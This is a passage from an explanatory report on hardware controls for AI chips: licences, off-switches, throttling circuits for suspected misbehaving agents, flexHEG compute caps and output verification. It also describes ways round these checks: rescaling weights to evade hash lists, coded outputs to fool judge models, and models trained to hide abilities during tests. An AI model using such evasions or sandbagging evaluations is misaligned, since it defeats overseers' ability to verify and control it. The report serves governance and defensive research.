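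The developer can revoke permission to run the model by withholding the key the next time the server starts. A copy that is already running has its key, so it keeps running until the server restarts, unless the approved software also checks for permission at regular intervals. The customer can still run any other model on the same machine.

Mithril Security, a French startup, and the Future of Life Institute demonstrated an early version in 2023 on ordinary Intel processors. An owner could lease a model to a customer, who ran it on their own premises inside protected memory. The owner kept the weights secret and could track the customer's usage and cut off access.

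Some AI chips now use this method. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the H100 has dedicated circuits that encrypt its traffic with the host processor, and cloud companies rent out H100 servers that use them. Encryption should slow a model that fits on one GPU only slightly, because the weights cross the encrypted connection only once. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights loads in about 1.1 seconds over a connection that carries 64 gigabytes a second, and would load in about 11 seconds if encryption made the connection ten times slower. After that, the connection carries little more than prompts and answers, at a few bytes per token.

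Larger models are harder to protect because they are split across GPUs that exchange data several times in every layer. O'Gara and colleagues expect that the direct links between GPUs would need their own encryption circuits. NVIDIA advertises encrypted links for its newer Blackwell and Rubin generations, which could extend the method to models as large as DeepSeek-V3. But encryption only protects weights that nobody else has in readable form, so it can't restrict DeepSeek-V3 itself, which anyone can download unencrypted.

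### Offline licences

An offline licence applies to a whole chip, whatever model it runs. In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, a licence provider, such as a regulator, writes a short file containing the chip's ID, a licence number and the amount of computing allowed. The provider signs the file with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. It accepts the licence if the signature is valid, the ID matches its own and the licence number is higher than the last one it used.

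A meter on the chip then reduces the allowance as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced speed until the operator loads another licence. The chip never has to contact the provider directly, so staff could carry licences into a data centre with no internet connection.

The licence restricts different jobs depending on what the meter counts. The meter could count hours, energy, arithmetic operations or bytes moved to and from memory, and modern GPUs already track many of these. If a licence allowed as many arithmetic operations as an H100 can do in a month, a training run at full speed would use it up in a month. An H100 decoding text for one user does only about 1/295 as many operations as it could, so the same licence would last that user more than 24 years.

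O'Gara and colleagues report an argument for instead counting clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Cycles are fairly easy to track and roughly indicate how much arithmetic a training run has done. They add up at the same rate in training and text generation, so an A100 running at 1.41 billion cycles a second goes through about 5 trillion in an hour of either.

For a company with 1,000 chips, a 720-hour month of continuous use comes to

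1,000 chips × 720 hours = 720,000 chip-hours.

The provider would sign 1,000 licences, one for each chip. Each would last one month if the meter counts calendar time, or two months if it counts only running time and the chips run half the time.

A shorter licence gives the provider more chances to refuse. The table shows how much computing 1,000 chips could do per licence and how many licence periods they would need for a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's (about 2.8 million GPU-hours).

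| Length of licence | Chip-hours allowed | Periods needed for the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 24,000 | 117 |
| 1 week | 168,000 | 17 |
| 30 days | 720,000 | 4 |

If the company has 30-day licences and the provider discovers after ten days that it is breaking the rules, the company still has 480,000 chip-hours that nobody can take back. With daily licences, it has at most 24,000, but a one-day failure at the provider could stop every chip. Even one late licence holds up a training run, because the other chips have to wait for the missing chip's results.

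These licences would be most useful for chips sold to countries where theft or re-export is likely. A smuggled chip would work only until its last licence ran out, which would make it worth much less to a buyer.

No major AI chip needs such a licence today. The nearest commercial example that O'Gara and colleagues cite is Intel On Demand, under which customers must buy a licence to use certain functions of an Intel processor. Intel's customers have little reason to spend millions on breaking the lock, whereas a chip licence that enforced export rules would have to withstand well-funded opponents. O'Gara and colleagues say research on licences for AI chips is at an early stage, and they list open questions such as how to issue licences for hundreds of thousands of chips.

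### Foster's plan for a licence to operate

In early May 2025, US lawmaker Bill Foster planned a bill to track exported chips and prevent them from starting up without a proper licence under export rules, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). The article describes preventing startup as technically more complex than tracking. Ten days later, eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require verification of where chips are, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

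Foster kept arguing for the other half of his plan in a talk later that month, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025), where he proposed time-limited licences for chips and international cooperation on licensing GPUs. In November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), he announced a bill for the following year that would require every advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting.

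"Connecting" could mean starting up or joining a network. A chip that won't start without a licence is useless to a smuggler, but one that only can't join a network without a licence might still run a small model by itself. The length of the licence also matters, because if a chip checks it once and keeps it forever, the government has no later chance to refuse permission.

For now, Congress is considering more limited measures. In the week of 30 November, The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* listed the chip bills lawmakers were promoting. The bills covered location tracking, remote access, chipmaking equipment and congressional review of export rules, but not a licence to operate.

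### Off-switches spread through the chip

A licence scheme that relies on one small security circuit fails if an attacker breaks that circuit. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate checkers, called security blocks, into each chip. Petrie, of the Future of Life Institute, had earlier designed a licence that would use chips' existing security hardware. He considers that earlier version quicker to introduce but more vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks.

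Each security block would perform a small but essential part of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or routing data. Without permission, the block would stop doing so and the chip's calculations would fail. Attackers usually need to find only one weak point, but Petrie argues that if the checks are spread through the chip, anyone trying to unlock it would have to defeat the blocks throughout the chip without damaging the working circuits beside them.

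The blocks don't wait for an "off" signal, since nobody can be sure of getting one to a stolen chip that may be shielded and offline. They work like a dead man's switch, which acts when permission stops arriving. A renewal takes four steps:

1. Each block generates a random number, which the chip sends to the authoriser through its owner.
2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for this number.
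3. The block checks the signature with a public key built permanently into its circuits.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.

The allowance then falls by one with each operation the block performs, and the block stops when it reaches zero.

The random numbers make each licence usable only once. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each would use about 3.65 trillion licences over five years if each block's licence were renewed twice a day. (Petrie's paper gives 36 trillion, apparently a slip.) A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new number matches one already used is about 1 in 10²⁶.

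The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates 40,000 transistors for each, mostly for checking signatures. With 10,000 blocks, the total is

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. If the blocks took up the same share of the chip's area, they would cover about 4 square millimetres.

Besides taking up space, so many blocks could make a chip less reliable. If a manufacturing fault stopped one block in a million, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1 percent chance of containing a faulty one. Manufacturers can often disable a faulty core and sell the rest of the chip, but a design error shared by every block would be much more serious. Petrie acknowledges that flaws could block legitimate use and expects the usual methods for testing chip components to reduce the risk.

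Restarts could also cause trouble, because every allowance begins at zero when a chip powers on. After a power cut, every chip in a data centre would need a new licence before it could work, even if its old one had days left. Petrie suggests keeping satellite links or physical deliveries in reserve. He also suggests making licences last for days so that operators have time to restore a lost connection, though this would not help after a restart.

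Each renewal also requires the chip to send data out. At 16 bytes per random number, 1,000 blocks would send 16 kilobytes and 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. Petrie notes that even this tiny amount may worry operators of data centres kept offline for security, who would have to be sure that the numbers didn't conceal other data.

He suggests including several kinds of block so that a flaw in one kind would not disable the whole system. One alternative replaces random numbers with a counter in memory that can be written only once. Its 2,000 bits would cover daily licences for about five and a half years. After that, the block could not record another licence, so a design that relied on it would also need a plan for older chips.

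Petrie estimates the size of his proposed design from published circuits and compares possible attacks with defences, but reports no prototype or simulation. His main aim is to prevent a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Testing whether the design would achieve this would require experts to try to break real chips.

Such chips would also take years to design, and even longer to replace older ones. But growth in computing power could speed up the replacement. Petrie cites research finding that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that pace continued and every new chip had security blocks, chips with blocks would provide half the total computing power ten months after sales began and three-quarters after twenty months.

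The paper doesn't settle who should authorise chips, though it mentions national regulators and groups of countries. It recommends requiring several parties to sign each licence. It also recommends keeping backups of the signing keys in different places, because losing every copy would permanently disable the chips.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A complete shutdown also stops any harmless work on the same chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani et al., 2026) describes circuits that would slow language models while other programs kept most of their speed. The circuits are meant for cases where someone suspects that an AI agent is misbehaving but isn't sure. The agent couldn't control them through software, even if it had broad access to the computer it ran on.

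The circuits can limit the GPU's on-chip memory in four ways. They can reduce the size of the cache that all cores share, lengthen the delay before it returns data, lower the rate at which it sends data, or reduce the number of simultaneous accesses to the memory inside each core. Ma and Forzani tested these limits in a detailed simulation of an A100. The strongest setting cut the cache size, data rate or number of accesses to an eighth of normal, or made the delay eight times as long.

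| Limited resource | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode | Added one-bit storage circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the shared cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Delay of the shared cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Data rate of the shared cache | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Access to memory inside each core | 63% | 17% | 0 |

An 80 percent loss makes a job take five times as long. The results differ between prefill and decode because they use the cache differently. Prefill reuses the same data many times, so a smaller cache forces the chip to fetch that data again from high-bandwidth memory. Delays matter less in prefill because the chip has enough other arithmetic to do while it waits for data. Decode reuses little data, but the chip often has nothing else to do while it waits, so a longer delay slows decode directly.

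Two limits used together usually slow a chip less than they would if they acted independently, because the first bottleneck hides part of the second. For example, if each limit alone halves the speed, the two together usually leave the chip running at more than a quarter of its normal speed. The main exception in prefill is a smaller cache combined with slower high-bandwidth memory, because the smaller cache sends more requests to the slower memory.

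The four added circuits are small. Together they need 26,200 one-bit storage circuits, or less than a million transistors at a few dozen each, compared with 400 million for Petrie's 10,000 security blocks. The smaller total leaves out simple logic and the circuit that would check whether an order to slow down is genuine. Ma and Forzani give no figure for the power the circuits would use.

They also measured how quickly three of the limits take effect in prefill. Limits on access to core memory and on the cache's data rate take effect within about 7,000 clock cycles. A limit on cache size takes about 80,000, because old data stays in the cache until new data replaces it. At the A100's clock speed, 80,000 cycles last about 57 microseconds, not the 50 milliseconds the paper states. Either delay is short compared with the time a model takes to write an answer.

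Ma and Forzani ran six non-AI programs, including scientific calculations, graphics and format conversion, to see how the limits would affect other work. The three limits on the shared cache slowed these programs much less than they slowed the language model. The same was true of the limit on core memory, except for one physics simulation that relies heavily on that memory. Switching off whole cores slowed the model and nearly every other program.

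Six sample programs are too few to show that other users would notice little difference. The language-model tests used texts of at most 4,096 tokens, so the results may not apply to long documents. Ma and Forzani expect similar effects on newer GPUs because those GPUs have the same basic kinds of memory, but they have not tested any.

The circuits also can't distinguish dangerous language models from useful ones. They respond to a pattern of memory use common to language models, so they would slow a hospital's model as much as an agent attacking a bank. Slowing a chip doesn't make a model's answers worse, but Ma and Forzani argue that the user must either wait longer or switch to a weaker model. The delay could limit an agent that has to act thousands of times and give its operators time to investigate, but it would hold up a single dangerous answer by only a few minutes.

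Their design needs a trusted authority or a detector on the chip to order the slowdown. An order from an authority outside the chip may never arrive, a problem that Petrie's dead man's switch avoids. Engineers could combine the two ideas by making a chip slow down when its offline licence expires. A late renewal would then delay a hospital's work without stopping it.

Operators can also slow or stop a model with ordinary software, and a bill in Congress relies on this. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, July 2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. According to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and, if an operator offers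 them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year.

Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, and a company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in late November. It needs no new chips, but it depends on the company obeying. A fine has little effect on someone running a stolen model on smuggled chips, a case that hardware switches would address.

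### Limits on joining chips together

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips with fast links between them. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to limit how many chips can work together without slowing the individual chips.

In a "fixed set", the manufacturer joins a certain number of chips into a pod, where they exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. Suppose several pods try to train one model with 70 billion weights, and each pod can send 1 gigabyte a second to the outside. Each pod regularly has to share its proposed change to every weight. At 16 bits per change, that is 140 gigabytes, which takes 140 seconds to send once, compared with less than a tenth of a second over the links between Rubin GPUs in a rack.

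The same limit would hardly affect a company that uses the pod to serve customers. A pod generating 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends out only 0.4 megabytes a second. A fixed set could therefore make large training runs much harder while allowing small ones and nearly all inference. The limit is far stricter than the one on the H800, whose links still carried 400 gigabytes a second.

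The other method is an adjustable cap on the number of chips that can exchange data. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before communicating with it. A trusted body, perhaps a regulator, can raise or lower the cap. The chips check the cap from time to time and reduce or stop their communication if the body has lowered it. An owner who loses permission for a large cluster can still use the chips separately.

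Encrypted links could enforce such a cap, because chips need the right keys to exchange readable data. The encryption would also protect a model's weights from anyone listening in on the connection, which gives developers their own reason to want it.

A fixed set of chips doesn't need its permission renewed, but it is awkward to maintain. Chips in large clusters regularly fail, so the operator needs an approved way to add replacements to the set. An adjustable cap avoids this problem but requires a reliable way to count chips. A chip or network switch can detect only the devices connected to it, and the management software that covers the whole cluster is under the owner's control. O'Gara and colleagues leave open which part should do the counting.

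They also expect cluster limits to lose more of their value than licences would if developers learn to train good models with less communication between chips. Nobody sells AI chips with either kind of limit as a policy measure, though some of the necessary parts exist.

### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

NVIDIA rejects built-in controls that can disable its chips. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated in August 2025 that its GPUs had no such controls, after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks. His post for NVIDIA, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that such controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". If a single control can stop many chips, one stolen key or one flaw could affect all of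 them. The post points out that NVIDIA's GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars.

The main precedent for chips and models that run only with permission is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993 for encrypting phone calls. The government kept a copy of each chip's key so that it could listen in with legal authority. Researchers found serious flaws in the system, few customers wanted it, and the government gave it up within a few years.

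The comparison is only partly fair. The Clipper Chip gave the government access to private conversations, whereas an offline licence gives its issuer no access to the owner's data. Someone who stole a licensing key could authorise chips without permission, but couldn't decrypt anything with it. However, the Clipper Chip suggests that dividing control may not win people's trust. Two government agencies each held half of every key, much like the shared signing that Petrie recommends, and customers still didn't want the chip.

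Using thousands of blocks, as Petrie proposes, addresses NVIDIA's argument about flaws inside the chip, provided that the blocks don't all share the same mistake. The chips would still depend on whoever signs the licences. To reduce that risk, Petrie proposes shared signing, backups and separate keys for different batches, so that losing control of one key would affect only some chips. Ma and Forzani agree with NVIDIA that a full shutdown creates a single point of failure, and suggest slowing chips down instead. But a false order to slow a million chips by 80 percent would still do a great deal of damage.

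The risk to medical scanners and radar depends on which chips the rules cover. According to O'Gara and colleagues, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule limited to them would exclude most of the equipment on NVIDIA's list. The rule would still affect a hospital that sends its scans to a data centre for analysis. Such users would need a grace period or a backup on chips that need no licence.

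NVIDIA also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and contrasts it with a phone's "remote wipe", which the owner chooses to use. A publicly announced licence would not be a secret backdoor, but it would resemble the dealer's remote control in that the owner couldn't decline it. H100 owners already depend partly on NVIDIA, because the chip starts only firmware that the company has signed. But a chip with valid firmware keeps working without further action from NVIDIA, while a chip with an offline licence eventually stops unless the provider renews the licence.

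A licence could also benefit NVIDIA. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments might allow more exports if they trusted chips to stop working after diversion, but think this would require very high confidence in the mechanism. Chip makers could also use such controls to enforce their own terms, for instance against customers who build data centres out of cheaper gaming GPUs. This may make customers more suspicious, since a control built for national security could also help a manufacturer charge them more.

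NVIDIA's 2025 post recommends software that customers use with their knowledge and consent. The company has since decided to require some overseas cloud companies to use its tracking software, but the new measures CBS News lists don't include a way to switch off a chip remotely.

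## Whether a chip can enforce rules about the work it does

A licence lets its issuer stop a chip, but the issuer still has to find out what the chip is computing. Under a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a second processor beside the AI chip would check the chip's work against agreed rules and report only the result. Two rival governments could then verify each other's claims without seeing each other's models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the idea, which originated with co-author David Dalrymple. FlexHEG is still a design, although an early prototype takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use.

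### The enclosure and the guarantee processor

In the full design, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and the second processor, called the guarantee processor. *Part II* of the same study (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the enclosure could detect a break-in. A fine wire mesh runs through the walls, and drilling or cutting into them changes the mesh's electrical resistance. The enclosure then erases the chip's secret keys and can also destroy the chip, for example by discharging capacitors into its circuits. A battery keeps the sensors working if someone unplugs the machine.

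Cooling makes it harder to protect a chip from tampering. A GPU that gives off 1,200 watts has to shed that heat, and any opening for air or liquid is a possible way in for an attacker. Petrie and Aarne suggest a closed loop of liquid that passes its heat to a second loop at the enclosure wall. They concede that governments can probably break into the best enclosures available today, at a cost per chip that is hard to estimate.

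An enclosure that only shows signs of tampering would be easier to build, and would be enough if inspectors could visit and only wanted to know what the chips had done so far. Guaranteeing how the chips will be used in future requires the self-destruct mechanism, because an owner who is openly breaking an agreement doesn't mind leaving signs of tampering.

The guarantee processor would be small and have a published design, so that rivals could check it for hidden functions. In the strongest version, all instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through it, so it could monitor which programs the chip receives and what the chip exchanges with others. It might also read the chip's memory. It would encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips could use that data. For existing servers, Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guarantee processor in the network card, which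 already handles traffic to other servers. But data that GPUs in the same server exchange over their direct links doesn't pass through the card.

The guarantee processor could determine what a program does by requiring the operator to declare each operation, such as multiplying one table of numbers by another. It would then repeat a random part of the calculation and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne want it to match the computing power of one of the 192 cores on a Blackwell GPU.

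The rules are software, so the parties can change them. Suppose five governments each hold a signing key, and the guarantee processor installs new rules only if they carry valid signatures from at least three of the five. To prevent owners from ignoring updates, an offline licence could name the oldest version of the rules still allowed. With three-month licences, an owner could put off a new rule for up to three months. An update can also change the list of signers, so three governments could remove the other two unless the original rules prevent it. Making the rules permanent would protect owners from such abuse, but it would also prevent anyone from fixing mistakes.

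Petrie and colleagues list many checks that such a system might make, such as running an agreed test on a model and releasing only the score, which would hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the tester. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential evaluations with Anthropic on existing hardware. A rule could also block further training until a model passes the test. However, a developer might train the model to hide a dangerous ability during the test, and detecting this is an open problem.

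Another rule could require safeguards when people use the model. As with the encrypted models described earlier, only approved chips could decrypt the weights, and those chips would run the model only with a required filter.

### Counting the operations in a training run

Suppose the parties agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at full 16-bit speed would reach this cap in about 117 days.

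Each guarantee processor counts the operations its own chip has performed since it was last switched on. It can read the number from the chip's counters, calculate it from the programs the chip receives or estimate it from power use. Combining the chips' counts is harder because chips in a training run send results back and forth. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If each chip passed on only a single total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, giving 5,000 instead of 3,000.

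Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each chip keep a log with a separate entry for every chip that may have contributed to its data. The log travels with the data. The receiving chip compares the two logs and keeps the higher number for each contributor, s:

new entry for s = max(own entry for s, received entry for s)

total = sum of all entries.

| Step | Chip A's log | Chip B's log | Highest total |
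|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | empty | 2,000 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 3,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 3,000 |

With a million chips, the log takes up only about 30 megabytes. When the total reaches 10²⁶, the guarantee processor stops passing instructions and data, and the run halts. A chip's total may be out of date because other chips have kept working since their last exchange. If 10,000 H100s exchange results once a second, they can overshoot by about 10¹⁹ operations, or a ten-millionth of the cap.

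An operator could try to get around the cap by saving the weights, restarting the chips with their counters at zero and loading the weights again. But the saved file comes with a signed copy of the log, so the count continues from the old total. If the operator removes the log and passes the file off as ordinary training data, the guarantee processor treats it as data of unknown origin. It could then demand proof that an auditor has inspected the data, or that the data is at least three months old. With three-month delays, reaching 10²⁷ operations would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne say 30, which would be ten waits.)

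The count can still be too low or too high. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts and learns from the successful ones. If a chip discards a failed attempt without sending it on, that work may not be counted. The count can be too high because the log includes everything that could have affected a chip's data, so even a server that only answers users' questions would use up its allowance. Its operator would have to restart it occasionally from a signed copy of the model.

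A developer could also train several models below the cap and combine them into a larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect this to work less well than training one large model, and suggest setting the cap low enough to account for this workaround. A cap on training computation is still among the most promising uses of flexHEG, because hardware can count operations.

### Blocking harmful outputs

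A rule against harmful answers is much harder for a chip to enforce. The guarantee processor could turn the tokens back into text, but even the full text may not show whether an answer is harmful. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for security flaws, where the output is the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. To block harmful outputs, the hardware therefore needs outside help, either a list of approved models or a second model that judges the text.

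A 2026 online post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes that GPUs refuse to load any model without a safety certificate. Companies that run closed models can filter and monitor them on their own servers, but nobody does this for an open-weight model on someone else's machine. The author compares the proposed certificates to those that websites use for encrypted connections, but acknowledges that engineers know how to verify encryption, whereas nobody can reliably establish that a model is safe.

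The author therefore suggests that a certificate might confirm only that the model is the developer's original version. This would block copies that someone has retrained to stop refusing dangerous requests. To spare researchers and hobbyists, the rule could apply only to very capable models, such as those at or above ASL-3, one of the risk levels in Anthropic's safety policy.

The post proposes putting the check in CUDA, the NVIDIA software through which most AI programs use its GPUs. But CUDA runs on a computer that the owner controls, so a determined owner could alter it. A commenter recommends building the check into the chip, much as iPhones refuse software that Apple hasn't signed. Because CUDA's code isn't public, the author's demonstration uses the protected memory of AMD server processors instead. The demonstration doesn't show that a GPU could enforce the rule.

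### An approved list

A list needs little computing. The authority signs the hash of a model's weights, and the chip recalculates the hash when it loads them. The harder part is making sure that the chip recognises a model as a model. If the authority listed only banned models, an owner could double every weight in a table, W, and halve the result:

½(2W)x = Wx.

The hash would change even though the answers stayed the same. An exemption for weaker models has a similar loophole, because an owner could describe a powerful model as a weak one or as a weather simulation. The chip would have to refuse everything that isn't on the list, or allow other work only under separate limits. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar scheme in which authorities sign popular models and other common programs as safe, and owners need a licence to run anything else on a large cluster.

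Such a list would take away much of what makes open-weight models useful. Every quantized copy and fine-tuned version has a different hash and would need its own approval. Approving only the original wouldn't be enough, because two 4-bit copies of the same model can differ in how often they refuse. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Reviewing each one for an hour would take about a thousand people working full-time for a year.

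The list would also block harmless models that nobody has reviewed, and it would not stop users from misusing approved ones. Petrie and colleagues warn against approvals that nobody can withdraw, because a model's dangers may become clear only long after its release.

### A model that judges outputs

A second model could check the answers instead, which would leave owners free to modify the first but take much more computing. A guarantee processor with 1/192 of a B200's arithmetic speed could perform about 23 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A checking model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token, so it could process at most about 1,500 tokens a second on that processor. The B200 can generate about 6,600 a second with Qwen 3 32B. The checking model would have to be much smaller or run on the main chip, where it would add about a quarter to the arithmetic and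 use memory that would otherwise hold users' texts.

Even an accurate judge would block many harmless answers, because harmful ones are rare. Suppose a data centre produces a million answers a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the judge catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would block 95 harmful answers and about 10,000 harmless ones.

A determined owner could get around the judge by asking the model to write in a code and decoding the answer elsewhere. Owners could also reword a request until the answer passes, with nobody watching. Petrie and Aarne point out the same weakness in programs that classify workloads. The judge would also read every private conversation, even if the text never left the enclosure, and whoever updates the judge would decide which answers people may receive.

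Secure hardware could at most guarantee that the judge runs unaltered. How many harmful answers get through would still depend on how good the judge is, so the claim that a chip could block harmful outputs is too strong.

### Confirming which model produced an answer

A narrower task is to confirm that an answer came from the model the provider names. Customers may want to know they aren't getting a cheaper model than they paid for, and inspectors may want to know the public is using the model they tested. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using confidential computing to check that the model in public use has the same code and weights as the one tested.

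In one of two methods that Baker and colleagues describe, the chip signs a certificate stating that a particular model produced this output from this prompt. Some companies already use the underlying technology. A reader of the GPU proposal reports chatting with Kimi K3, an open-weight model, through Tinfoil, which runs models on NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing. An attestation that included the hash of the weights could also identify the model. But such a certificate is only as reliable as the chip's security, and the same reader says an expert thinks NVIDIA's version probably hasn't been tested much.

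The other method relies less on the provider's chips. The provider records its prompts and answers, and a verifier runs a random sample again on a trusted machine. If the provider used a different model for 1 percent of the answers, the chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

The sample can stay this small even if the provider has produced billions of answers. However, even if the provider is honest, a rerun may give a slightly different answer, because batch size and chip type affect rounding. The verifier has to reproduce the original setup or accept small differences, and if it accepts them, a provider might be able to pass off a quantized copy as the original model. The provider could also leave answers out of its records. To detect that, the verifier needs to know how much computing the chips did in total and whether the declared work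 accounts for it.

### What remains unsolved on the chip

A RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues, which had not been formally peer reviewed, draws on 18 interviews with experts. It describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect cheating without the others. The on-chip layer uses the AI chip's own security features and gives the clearest view of the chip's work, but it has the most serious security problems.

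Even software with access to a chip's memory and programs can't yet reliably identify a model that the operator has disguised, for example by hiding its weights in data that looks harmless. Confirming that a finished chip matches its published design involves removing its layers one by one and scanning them, and inspectors need a better way to do this.

Existing security features have a discouraging record. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technology. Some flaws are in the circuits, so they can't be fixed without replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They attribute part of the problem to using the same chip for the work and the checking, because chip makers have a commercial reason to favour speed over security.

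### Checks outside the chip

Baker and colleagues count flexHEG among the off-chip methods because the guarantee processor can be a separate device. Their simpler version is a network tap, which records random samples of the data chips or servers exchange. At 100 gigabytes a second, recording everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Proving from such samples that the chips ran only the declared job is still an open problem. Taps between individual chips would reveal more but require changes to some of the fastest and most proprietary parts of the machine.

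Sensors could instead measure power use and other physical signals. The verifier would estimate how much work the chips did, compare it with the declared jobs and rerun samples of those jobs. This can reveal a large secret project, but the estimates are too rough to catch a small one. An operator might also fake the declared job, for instance with "training" code that replaces the weights with ones prepared earlier.

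Scher and Thiergart see promise in limiting how much data can enter and leave a group of chips, like the fixed sets described earlier. Inspectors could verify such a limit without seeing any code, but they would need physical access to the chips.

The remaining three layers rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, so a secret project of that size would involve many people who could reveal it. These methods need little new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work against a small, loyal team. They may also become less useful as AI systems do more of the research.

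Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but many of these answers are still only proposals. They expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

### Governing hardware instead of access to models

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues for hardware controls as an alternative to restricting open-weight models. Many countries can't train their own advanced models, so downloading a finished one is one of the few ways they can run AI locally and adapt it to their needs. Only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with GPUs, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance.

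Gomes expects that if governments restrict downloads without offering an alternative, people will turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services or suppliers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI. Gomes cites chip smuggling and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both are good evidence that people evade restrictions, but neither involves a ban on open-weight models, and a ban that some people evade can still reduce harm.

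Gomes also argues that restricting downloads doesn't solve the problem of fine-tuning. In a 2024 experiment, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to weaken the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten training examples and for less than $0.20. But OpenAI can screen training data and close accounts, which nobody can do once someone has downloaded a model's weights.

Gomes would therefore leave the weights open and put controls on the chips that run them. Chips would attest to the jobs they run, and jobs without an attestation could use only a limited amount of computing. Gomes doesn't think hardware controls are enough and would add software safeguards, legal liability and an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

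The main objection is that this hardware is unproven. FlexHEG is still a design, and governments can probably defeat the best existing enclosures. Millions of chips already in use have no comparable mechanism, a problem Gomes acknowledges.

The fine-tuning example is also a problem for Gomes's own proposal, because a limit on computing can't stop a change that needs only ten examples. A small model can also run on a gaming PC without any special security circuits. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEG could govern only the models that need the most computing. It might eventually control how data centres run a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, but it would do little about small models on laptops.

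A government that restricts a model can still allow its release later, but one that allows the release because it expects hardware controls to work can't take the weights back if those controls fail.

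## Who would control the supply of computing power

Whoever signs the licences, runs the location servers or updates the list of approved models gains power over everyone who uses the chips. That power is greater when users cannot get equally good chips elsewhere. Most currently cannot, because a few companies control each stage of making them.

### A few companies at each stage

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares designers by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. On this measure, Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, and Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, 880,000. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million in the third quarter, about a third of NVIDIA's quarterly average, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. These designers, together with Amazon and AMD, account for most of the world's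 AI computing capacity.

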